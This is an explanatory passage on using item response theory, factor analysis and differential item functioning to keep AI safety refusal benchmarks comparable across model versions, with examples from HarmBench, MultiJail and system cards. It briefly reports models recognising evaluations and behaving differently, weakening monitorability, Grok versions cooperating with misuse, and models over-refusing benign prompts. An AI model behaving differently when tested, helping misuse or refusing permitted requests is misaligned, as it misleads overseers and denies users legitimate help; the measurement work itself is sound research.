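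The quickest check uses the correlations between items, or between benchmark scores, across models. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If eight scores all correlate at 0.6, the first eigenvalue is 5.2 and the other seven are each 0.4. If the scores form two unrelated groups of four, with correlations of 0.6 inside each group, two eigenvalues are 2.8 and the other six are 0.4.

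Chance correlations produce some large eigenvalues, especially when there are few models. The evaluator therefore simulates random responses for the same number of models and items, and counts how many of the real eigenvalues exceed the simulated ones. This count estimates the number of traits, but it can be too high, because items of very different difficulty can produce extra large eigenvalues even when there is only one trait.

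A more direct check is to fit IRT models with different numbers of traits. Multidimensional IRT extends the 2PL to

P(refusal) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where an item has a separate discrimination for each trait, and d sets how readily models refuse it overall. In an exploratory fit, any item may draw on any trait. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides beforehand which items belong to which trait.

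Adding traits to an IRT model always allows a closer fit to the data, so the evaluator hides some responses, fits each model to the rest, and compares how well the models predict the hidden ones. A common measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of the actual response. Lower values are better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

Finally, the evaluator estimates how strongly the traits correlate across models. If the correlation r is close to 1, the traits rank models almost identically, and how a prompt set weights them hardly matters. In the example, if each trait has a standard deviation of 1, the false change in θ from switching sets has a standard deviation of 0.4√(2(1 − r)). This is 0.57 when r is 0, 0.25 when r is 0.8 and 0.13 when r is 0.95.

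These methods can be unreliable on small data sets. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* tried two-trait fits on 15 smaller benchmarks, and 14 of the fits did not converge. A statistical factor also may not be a disposition. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analysed a test of basic deduction about which animals fear which, and found that the questions fell into three clusters according to their answers. One cluster consisted of 240 questions whose answer was "sheep". The models evidently differed in which animals they tended to name, as well as in any ability to deduce.

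A close match between θ and the raw score is not evidence of a single trait. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted one θ per model on each of six safety benchmarks, and the models' rankings by θ and by raw score correlated at 0.97 or higher on every benchmark. Both rankings come from the same responses, so if the responses mix two traits, θ and the raw score will both mix them.

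### Three kinds of prompt in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied all these checks to HarmBench, using the results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Of the 398 items, 199 are standard requests for harmful help, 99 are contextual requests with a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two judge models rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both judges gave it the top rating.

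Several eigenvalues after the first exceeded those from random data. The researchers then hid a fifth of the responses in each of five different splits and compared predictions of the hidden responses. The last column of the table shows log-loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the response that occurred.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
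| One trait, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten exploratory traits, 2PL | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits (standard, contextual, copyright), Rasch | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three traits (standard, contextual, copyright), 2PL | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each harm topic, 2PL | 0.255 | 77% |

The very poor result for the one-trait 2PL probably reflects a failure of the fitting procedure. A Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so the best 2PL can't fit the training responses worse than the Rasch model does. The published fit statistics imply that this one fit them much worse. Comparing the two Rasch models is fairer, and the three-trait model still beats the one-trait model by 0.263 to 0.330. Stewart and colleagues use the strongest one-trait model, at 0.322, for their main comparison, and it lost to the three-trait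 2PL in all five splits.

HarmBench's standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright correlations are lower because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training. A new version that has memorised more songs and books could therefore score worse on HarmBench without having become more willing to help with crime.

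Copyright does not seem to be the whole explanation. With the copyright items removed, separate standard and contextual traits still predicted better than one trait in all five splits (average log-loss 0.278 against 0.293). The gain is small, about one percentage point in typical probability, and the one-trait 2PL had already fitted badly on the full set. Stewart and colleagues say the result supports some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct dispositions.

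The hidden responses came from models whose other responses the researchers had used for fitting. The results therefore show that using several traits helps predict missing responses from these models, but not that the same traits would describe a new model.

### Strictness, truthfulness and a third factor

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for traits across benchmarks by running a factor analysis on 134 models' θs from eight safety benchmarks. Factor analysis searches for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

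The first factor is called refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means answering benign requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline. This factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). If an evaluator replaced HarmBench with Do-Not-Answer, the scores would probably not be comparable, even though the two might both seem to measure refusal of harmful requests.

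The third factor, contextual harm, is less well supported. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose θs correlate at 0.58. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching responses for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their factor names summarise the statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

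Their tests also give different numbers of factors. One form of the eigenvalue check supports three and another supports two. They also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items and predicted the responses of models left out of the fit, which is a stricter test than filling gaps in the responses of models included in it. A second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion favoured two traits. The researchers regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

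### Harmful and benign prompts in one benchmark

*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) fitted multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models' results on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was for, yet it found two main dimensions, which the institute identified as safety and general reasoning.

WildJailbreak contains both harmful prompts that try to bypass a model's refusals and benign prompts that test for over-refusal. Scores on the harmful prompts track the safety dimension, while scores on the benign ones track general reasoning more closely. Only 250 of the 2,250 items are benign, so the overall score mostly reflects safety, with a correlation of 0.90 (ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary for a latent dimension). XSTest has a more even split and correlates at 0.53 with safety and 0.46 with reasoning. If an evaluator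 added benign prompts to a set like WildJailbreak, a more capable version could score higher without responding any differently to harmful requests.

Some benchmarks that evaluators usually group under safety mainly track reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's standard and contextual prompts align with safety much more closely than its copyright prompts do. This result, from a different set of models, supports the separation of copyright in Stewart and colleagues' audit.

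BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer a hidden question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen hidden questions. The two dimensions also depend on the choice of the 16 benchmarks, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

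A comparison of versions depends on which traits move together in a single update, and correlations across a cohort of models don't show that. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two methods of training a model to resist harmful requests. The resulting models were about equally safe on HarmBench, but one refused almost every harmless prompt in OR-Bench-Hard, while the other refused about as many as the original model. Strict models usually over-refuse, but a developer may be able to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones.

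### Why another study found one main trait

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. On their main prompt set, MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. After they accounted for the main trait, responses to prompts in the same harm category were barely correlated, at 0.03 on average. On a second set, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline because their rule required a ratio above 3.

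Scores can pass that rule even when they measure more than one trait, because it only tests whether one trait dominates. Suppose eight scores form two groups of four, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. The first two eigenvalues are 4.4 and 1.2, a ratio of 3.7, so the scores pass even though the two underlying traits correlate at only 0.67. Scores measuring HarmBench's contextual and copyright traits, which correlate at 0.603, might well pass too.

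The studies also use different prompts. MultiJail covers many harmful topics, but it has no over-refusal or truthfulness section and no large block of copyright requests. When Stewart and colleagues modelled each HarmBench topic as a separate trait, the traits for topics other than copyright mostly correlated at 0.65 to 0.85. Both studies therefore suggest that a model's strictness about one kind of crime is a fairly good guide to its strictness about another. The clearest separate traits appear when a prompt set also includes benign questions or requests for copyrighted text.

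The choice of models may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from 16 base models, most of them run at several randomness settings, and 16 are versions of xAI's Grok. The Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 28% of prompts, compared with about 3% for DeepSeek's. One family that fails far more often than the others can produce a large first eigenvalue on its own. With more varied models, smaller differences between kinds of request might be easier to see.

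Differences in how the studies collected and scored responses could also explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt. In their simulation of a single trait, the first component accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten, so collecting only one response can make a single trait look weaker than it is. Random noise would not make several traits better at predicting hidden responses, so it can't account for the HarmBench result. Zhang and colleagues also counted the top two ratings on a five-point scale as safe, whereas Stewart and colleagues counted only the top one, so a slightly hedged refusal might count as safe in the first study and unsafe in the second.

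Zhang and colleagues cite research that traced refusal to a single direction in models' internal activity, but a shared mechanism can still respond differently to different requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. It describes a shared commitment to refuse, which then takes a different form for each type. Two model versions could share that mechanism and still differ in which requests trigger it.

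### Choosing what to report

Separate scores are the safest choice when the checks find several traits. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports over-refusal and harmful compliance separately because an overall refusal rate mixes them. Each trait then needs its own items and anchors. Separate scores are also less precise, because each is based on fewer prompts. Dividing 400 prompts equally among four traits roughly doubles the standard error of each score compared with using all 400 for one.

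A single composite can also be comparable over time if its weights stay fixed. In the example with danger and copyright, a composite of 0.5D + 0.5C would be 0 for both versions, which correctly shows no change. To calculate it, the evaluator has to estimate D and C separately, which requires prompts that differ in how much they depend on each trait. If every prompt in a set has the same weights, as in the example, no analysis can separate the two traits. The evaluator could instead build each new set to the same specification, so that θ remains the same mixture every year, but this works only if the specification controls the weights as well as the topics.

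The evaluator also has to decide what a high score should mean on each benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of models from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that a high score on all three meant more refusals. They call averages of opposed scores incoherent, but whether such an average makes sense depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The reversed average measures strictness. With one harmful and one benign set, the unreversed average of the two success rates equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's measure of how well a model separates prompts it should refuse from those it should answer. An evaluator may reasonably want that number, even though it takes more items to estimate.

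The weights express how much wrongly refusing a patient matters compared with helping a fraudster, so no statistical check can supply them. As with a standard mix of prompts, the evaluator should fix them in advance and publish the separate scores alongside the weighted one.

If there are too few models to test for separate traits, or too few prompts to score them, the evaluator can still make a narrower claim, such as "The new version refuses more of these direct requests for help with cybercrime." A paired test on those prompts is enough to support this claim, which doesn't assume that responses to the copyright, over-refusal and cybercrime prompts reflect the same disposition.

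## Finding prompts that behave differently from one version to the next

Any comparison based on θ or anchor prompts assumes that the prompts keep their locations from one version to the next. An evaluator can test part of this assumption by looking for prompts on which the versions differ by more or less than the difference in their overall strictness would predict.

Psychometricians call the assumption measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the definition that Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here, it is

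F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where X is the response, g is the group a language model belongs to, and F is the distribution of responses. Once we know how strict a model is, learning its version, release year or developer should not improve our prediction of whether it will refuse a prompt.

*Child development with the D-score* gives an example of how this can fail. Two children at the same stage of development may differ in whether they can climb stairs because only one of them grew up around stairs.

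Suppose models released in 2025 refuse a certain prompt 50% of the time and those released in 2026 refuse it 69% of the time, a rise of 0.8 in log odds. The rise reflects a real difference in θ if the 2026 models are also 0.8 stricter on the other prompts. But if they are no stricter on the others, models with the same θ respond differently to this prompt depending on their release year. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), or item drift when the groups come from different periods.

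Groups can differ greatly in θ without any detectable DIF. Closed models passed far more HarmBench items than open-weight models did, but when Stewart and colleagues compared models with similar θ values, they found no item that clearly favoured either group.

### Comparing equally strict models

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts language models into bands of similar strictness, usually by how many prompts they refuse in total, and compares the groups within each band. The table shows invented results for one prompt and 60 models from each year.

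| Band | 2025 models that refuse | 2026 models that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Middle | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Strict | 8 of 10 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| All | 24 of 60 (40%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

The refusal rate is 35 points higher in 2026, partly because more of the 2026 models are strict. If the 2026 models in each band had refused at that band's 2025 rate, 36 of the 60 (60%) would have refused. The larger share of strict models therefore accounts for 20 points of the rise, and the other 15 are specific to this prompt.

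The test combines the bands into one odds ratio,

OR = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N),

where A and B are the numbers of 2026 models that refuse and answer, C and D are the same for 2025, and N is the number of models in the band. Here the ratio is 7.25/3.00 = 2.4, so a 2026 model has about 2.4 times the odds of refusing this prompt as an equally strict 2025 model. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of the ratio, 0.88, estimates how far the prompt's location has fallen.

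Even a shift this large is hard to confirm with 120 models. The test gives a p-value of about 0.09, which would drop to about 0.009 with twice as many models in every cell.

The odds ratio can also miss a prompt that shifts in opposite directions for lax and strict models. Suppose refusals rise from 20% to 40% in the lax band and fall from 80% to 60% in the strict one, with equal numbers of models from each year in both bands. The changes cancel and the ratio is exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect this pattern:

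logit P(refusal) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G).

S is the model's strictness score, and G is 0 for 2025 models and 1 for 2026 models. If β₃ is zero, β₂ is a shift that applies equally at every level of strictness. Otherwise, the size of the shift depends on how strict the model is.

A likelihood-ratio test fits an IRT model twice, once with the same location for the prompt in both groups and once with a separate location for each. The second fit is always at least as good, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the log-likelihood rises from −4,210.0 to −4,206.2, the test statistic is twice the difference, or 7.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.6% of the time.

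These tests need a set of stable prompts to measure strictness. If some of those prompts have drifted, the test may match models that aren't equally strict, and stable prompts can look unstable. The usual remedy is purification, in which the evaluator removes the flagged prompts from the strictness score, recalculates it, retests every prompt, and repeats until the list of flagged prompts stops changing.

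Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, criticise the common practice of testing each item in turn with a likelihood-ratio test. The test compares a model in which the item's difficulty is the same in both groups with one in which it can differ. Both models assume that every other item is stable, so if a second item has drifted, both are wrong, and the tests tend to flag everything. Purification did not fully solve the problem when Bechger and his colleagues tried it on an IQ test, as many of the flagged items had kept the same difficulty relative to one another.

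With 400 stable prompts, tests at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. To limit such false alarms, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets with no DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%.

### When each version is a single respondent

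An evaluator comparing a new version with its predecessor has only one model on each side, so there are no groups to match. If the old version answers a prompt once and the new one refuses it once, the difference could come from chance, a general change in strictness, or something specific to that prompt.

One solution is to send each prompt many times to both versions and estimate an item-by-version interaction, written γ:

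logit p_iv = θ_v − b_i + γ_iv.

Suppose the old version refuses a prompt in 25 of 50 tries and the new one in 40 of 50. The log odds of refusal rise by 1.39, with a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/25 + 1/40 + 1/10) = 0.45. If the log odds for the typical prompt rose by 0.4, the rise for this one was about 1.0 larger, or 2.2 standard errors. That would be fair evidence of an unusual change if the evaluator had chosen the prompt in advance, but it is weak evidence if they found the prompt by searching through hundreds. With 200 tries for each version, the standard error would be half as large.

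If a version refuses a prompt on every try or on none, the estimated log odds of refusal are infinite. Adding 0.5 to the counts of refusals and non-refusals keeps the estimate finite, though listing these prompts separately is often clearer.

An interaction can occur without drift, because any two models will respond differently to some prompts for reasons that have nothing to do with time. Collecting more responses will only confirm that the difference is real, not that it is drift. It helps to know how large these differences usually are. If the same calculation for the two previous versions gives excesses with a standard deviation of 0.7, an excess of 1.0 is not unusual.

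The other solution is to pool related models, such as those a developer released before a policy change and those it released afterwards. The evaluator can then match models on strictness, but the result describes a generation of models, so a prompt that behaves differently only in the latest version may not show up.

Pooling also makes it easy to overstate the evidence. The study of MultiJail's harmful prompts in ten languages ran most of its models at several randomness settings. Two configurations of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, while configurations of different models with nearly equal failure rates differed by 0.47. Four settings of one model therefore provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of one respondent than of four. If they always responded identically, treating them as independent would make the standard error half its correct size.

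### Five prompts with two explanations

Suppose an evaluator has sampled responses to five prompts so many times that sampling error is negligible. From one version to the next, the log odds of refusal rose by 0.8 on four prompts and fell by 0.4 on the fifth. Each change equals the change in θ minus the change in the prompt's location, so the results have at least two explanations.

| Prompt | Change in log odds | Change in location if θ rose by 0.8 | Change in location if θ fell by 0.4 |
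|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.8 | 0 | −1.2 |

Either the new version is stricter by 0.8 and prompt 4 drifted, or it is laxer by 0.4 and the other four drifted. Both explanations fit the responses perfectly, so collecting more responses to these prompts would not help us choose between them.

Most evaluators would choose the explanation that only one prompt drifted. This is reasonable if drift is rare, but evaluators can't tell from the responses whether it is. If the developer had found prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a published test and trained the new version to refuse them, prompt 4 would be the only reliable one, and the new version really would be less strict.

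Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, therefore define DIF for pairs of items. Responses don't determine how difficult any single item is, only how difficult it is relative to others. Under both explanations, prompt 4 moved by 1.2 relative to each of the others, and those four did not move relative to one another. An evaluator can test each pair with

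z = (change in item i − change in item j) / SE of the difference.

If each change has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the difference between prompt 4's change and any other prompt's has a standard error of 0.42, and the absolute value of z is 2.8. This is good evidence that the two prompts changed by different amounts, but it doesn't identify which one drifted.

The choice of anchors can have serious consequences. Bechger and colleagues imagine three arithmetic questions that pupils answer at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. Questions 2 and 3 keep the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but question 1's difficulty relative to them changes. One analyst might use questions 2 and 3 as anchors because they form the largest stable set. Another might use question 1 because subject experts consider it the only one that both groups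 should find easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass in the first and only about 10% in the second.

A test may not even have a majority of stable items. Bechger and colleagues also examined 15 questions from an IQ test that 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 took on paper. The questions looked identical in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed. They seemed to fall into clusters of seven, five and three questions, with stable relative difficulties within each cluster, so even the largest cluster contained fewer than half of the questions.

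A simulation by the MultiJail researchers shows how the majority assumption can fail. They made a known share of 315 prompts drift, then had their procedure choose 40 anchors that looked stable. When a quarter of the prompts drifted in the same direction, 8% of the chosen anchors were drifting prompts. When half drifted in the same direction, 60% were, which is worse than choosing at random. When half drifted in balanced directions, only 4% were.

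If all five prompts in the example had risen by 0.8, the differences between them would have stayed the same, and no DIF test could have found a problem. The new version might be 0.8 stricter, or every location might have fallen by 0.8 because a new judge counts hedged answers as refusals. Matching models on their total refusals doesn't help, because those totals contain the same shift. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the responses. Rescoring the old responses with the new judge would reveal a change in scoring, and testing both versions on unpublished prompts could show whether the rise is confined to prompts the developer might have seen.

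### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used the Mantel–Haenszel test and a form of logistic regression to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. They matched the models first on a single overall θ, then on a separate θ for each type of prompt (standard, contextual and copyright), and finally on a separate θ for each of the seven harm topics.

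| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall θ | 13 | 17 |
| θ for each of three prompt types | 1 | 2 |
| θ for each of seven topics | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flagged items were probably flagged because the overall score mixes different traits. Suppose an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model have the same overall θ, but one is stricter about copyright and the other about cybercrime. They will differ on both kinds of items even if no individual item behaves unusually.

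This doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. If one developer's models were stricter on every copyright prompt, their copyright θs would be higher by the same amount. Matching on copyright θ would then remove the difference, and the test would flag nothing. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the narrower θs come from the items being tested and can absorb real differences between developers.

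The groups are also small, with 11 models on one side, so the tests could easily miss moderate DIF. But the tests may have flagged too many items under the single score, because models from the same developer aren't independent. Across the seven topics, both tests found the most DIF in cybercrime, where Mantel–Haenszel flagged two items and the regression flagged four. Those items would be worth examining by hand.

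### The same prompts in different languages

Translated tests provide more data on how often items behave differently, because the same language models can answer each question in every language. The MultiJail study modelled these differences with separate terms for each language model's general safety, each prompt's difficulty, each language's overall effect, and a gap, τ, for each combination of prompt and language. In a comparison of model versions, the overall language effect corresponds to a general change in strictness, and τ to the drift of a single prompt.

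The language effect and the average τ are hard to separate, just like the two explanations of the five prompts. Traditional purification found no usable anchors, because prompts that were stable in one language often weren't in another. When the researchers relaxed the rules, the estimated language effects and average gaps had a correlation of 0.94 in size, so the data could barely distinguish them. They solved this by choosing 40 fairly stable anchors and assuming that most prompts are stable, using a prior that pulls most gaps towards zero but allows a few large ones.

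The researchers had used English as the reference language, so they refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages in turn. On average, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries. The ranking of language models by safety was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88. An evaluator should be more cautious about naming the prompts that drifted than about ranking the language models.

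Some gaps came from mistakes in the prompts. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers checked 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to a US institution. Judges also disagreed on 18% of the responses behind the 100 largest gaps, compared with 10% elsewhere, so a few gaps may be scoring errors.

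In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found widespread DIF on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They gave about 100 language models the MGSM maths problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven. For each language, they used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and tested the rest for DIF against English.

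| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Language with most DIF | Swahili and Telugu (63%) | Swahili (69%) |

These percentages exclude the anchors. If all the anchors were stable, about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items had significant DIF. Successive versions of a model answering the same English prompt would probably show less DIF, because the wording doesn't change. However, the results are a good reason to treat a reworded prompt as a new item until an evaluator has tested it.

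Dhar and colleagues also found that difficulty was the most stable item parameter and discrimination the least. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the 11 MGSM languages was 0.54 for the items' difficulty rankings under the Rasch model and 0.19 for their discrimination rankings under the 2PL. The AI models tested all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for leading models. Still, an evaluator with few models should probably test for shifts in difficulty before shifts in discrimination.

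*Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates the effects of language and content, and uses the result to find questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. An evaluator comparing versions can similarly look for what the flagged prompts have in common.

### Why prompts drift

| What the flagged prompts have in common | Possible cause | A useful check |
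|---|---|---|
| Someone published them before the new version's training | Training on leaked prompts | Test unpublished prompts on the same topics |
| They concern one topic | A change of policy | Read the developer's policies and release notes |
| They look artificial | The new version recognises tests | Rewrite them to resemble real conversations |
| Judges disagree about the responses | A scoring problem | Have people label a sample |

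Leaked prompts are easiest to detect if the evaluator kept part of the original set private. Suppose refusals rise by 1.2 logits on the published prompts but only 0.2 on the private ones. The larger rise is real for the published prompts, but the private ones better predict how the model will respond to other requests.

A policy change may be what the evaluation should find. If a developer decides that its model should answer questions about lock-picking, the model will refuse those prompts less often, while its refusal rate on other prompts stays the same. A DIF test will flag the lock-picking prompts, and an evaluator who automatically discards flagged prompts will report that nothing changed. Those prompts are good evidence of the new policy even though they are poor anchors for comparing the two versions.

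Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledged that its methods for measuring this are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

If a new version recognises only the most artificial prompts, its responses to those prompts may shift relative to the others, which a DIF test can detect. If it recognises nearly all of them, the whole set may shift together. An evaluator can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but this check may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

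If an older version rarely recognised tests and a newer one nearly always does, refusals could rise because the model is more cautious when it recognises a test. The evaluator could check this by comparing the versions on conversations from real use. If refusals rise only on the test prompts, the rise in θ probably doesn't describe ordinary behaviour.

### Dropping, freeing or keeping flagged prompts

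An evaluator can drop a flagged prompt from the analysis, free it, or keep it. Freeing it means still using its responses but giving the prompt a separate location in each group, as if it were two different prompts. Keeping it means continuing to treat its location as fixed. The table shows each option applied to prompt 4 in the five-prompt example, assuming that the other four are stable and that the evaluator estimates the change in θ by averaging the changes in log odds.

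| Treatment of prompt 4 | Estimated change in θ | What happens to the prompt's own change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | +0.8 | It disappears from the results |
| Free | +0.8 | The evaluator can report it as a shift of 1.2 in location |
| Keep | +0.56 | It lowers the estimated change in strictness |

Dropping a prompt is the best choice when it is defective, for example because it was mistranslated. But dropping prompts also narrows what the test covers. If most of the flagged prompts concern fraud, the remaining set may barely test how the model handles fraud, even though its θ is more stable.

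Freeing a prompt is usually better if the prompt is still valid. With only two versions, a freed prompt adds nothing to the estimate of how θ changed, because its separate locations can explain any difference. In a larger calibration, the freed prompt still helps to rank the language models within each year. With few models, though, the estimates of its separate locations may be very imprecise.

Keeping the prompt makes sense if the shift is small enough to be chance, since removing every prompt that looks slightly unusual would throw away good data. It is also the right choice for a plain refusal rate on a fixed set, because that rate describes how the versions responded to all the prompts in the set, whatever the reason.

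When the items form several large clusters, Bechger and colleagues suggest the alternative of keeping every item and reporting the difference between groups separately for each cluster. In the five-prompt example, refusals rose by 0.8 on one cluster and fell by 0.4 on the other. This way, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which cluster is stable, but a cluster of one prompt is very weak evidence of a general tendency.

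The choice can change the conclusion, so the evaluator should set the rule before seeing the results. The rule could specify the smallest shift that counts as drift, which prompts will serve as anchors, and what to do with prompts affected by an announced policy change. If the cause of a shift remains unknown, the evaluator can report the change in θ with and without the flagged prompts. For the five prompts, this would mean reporting +0.56 with them and +0.8 without, and warning that both figures would be wrong if prompt 4 were the only stable one.

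## Keeping a series of results comparable as prompts are replaced

An evaluator who runs the same test for years has to choose how quickly to replace the prompts. If the prompts never change, old and new results stay directly comparable, but the set may saturate or leak into training data. If the evaluator replaces every prompt at once, the new set avoids both problems, but the two sets share no prompts that could link their results.

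### A refusal test that xAI reused

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which consists of several thousand requests in six languages that break xAI's policies. A separate model judges whether Grok refused or helped. Grok 4.20's violation rate, the share of requests it helped with, is 0.00.

Because xAI rounds to two decimals, a score of 0.00 could be any rate below 0.5%. On a set of 4,000 prompts, a version that gave 19 harmful answers would get the same published score as one that gave none. xAI also doesn't say whether it used the same judge as for Grok 4.

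The versions did differ on another test in the same card. In an automated audit with made-up scenarios, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of chat scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 16% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 4.20. The audit tests a broader kind of behaviour than direct requests do, but a reader who saw only the 0.00 would not know that anything had changed.

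A saturated set can still reveal a large decline, but the evaluator also needs harder prompts to measure smaller changes. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single-message requests about elections. In longer conversations, where a simulated user kept trying to get harmful help, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5.

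### Replacing prompts in stages

Suppose a test has 500 prompts. The evaluator keeps 100 of them as private anchors and divides the other 400 into four blocks of 100. At each release, a new block replaces the oldest one. Consecutive sets then share 400 prompts, and sets four releases apart share only the anchors.

International school tests do something similar. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) are designed so that each assessment shares 60% of its items with the next. The 2007 and 2011 TIMSS eighth-grade mathematics tests shared 126 items.

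The anchors should cover every category and a wide range of locations. With five topics and four bands of location, 100 anchors allow five for each combination. The locations should extend above and below the θs of current versions, because later versions may be much stricter or laxer.

Developers can see anchor prompts even if they are never put online, because every test of a hosted model sends the prompts to the provider's servers. An evaluator can ask the provider not to store them, and can also reserve half of the anchors for every third release. A rise in refusals on the regular anchors but not on the reserved ones would then suggest a leak.

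When a block of prompts changes, the evaluator runs the old and new sets on both the previous and next model versions, which is called a bridging run. The table gives invented refusal rates.

| | Outgoing set | Incoming set |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | 70% | 64% |
| Next version | 75% | 69% |

An evaluator who ran each version only on its own set would report a fall from 70% to 69%. The bridging run shows that the next version's refusal rate is 5 points higher on either set, and that changing the prompts lowers the rate by 6 points. Because the sets share 400 prompts, the evaluator only has to run the last version on the 100 new prompts and the next version on the 100 they replaced. This has to be done before the developer withdraws the last version.

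The difference between two versions won't always be the same on the outgoing and incoming prompts. If the next version refused 5 points more on the outgoing set but 3 points less on the incoming set, the old prompts might have leaked, or the new set might measure something else. The evaluator should find out which before publishing the results as a single trend.

Before using the anchors to link the sets, the evaluator tests them for drift and drops or frees any that moved, following a rule chosen in advance. If a third of them have moved, relying on the bridging run is safer. The evaluator also stores every raw response with its prompt, settings and date so that a later judge can rescore the whole series.

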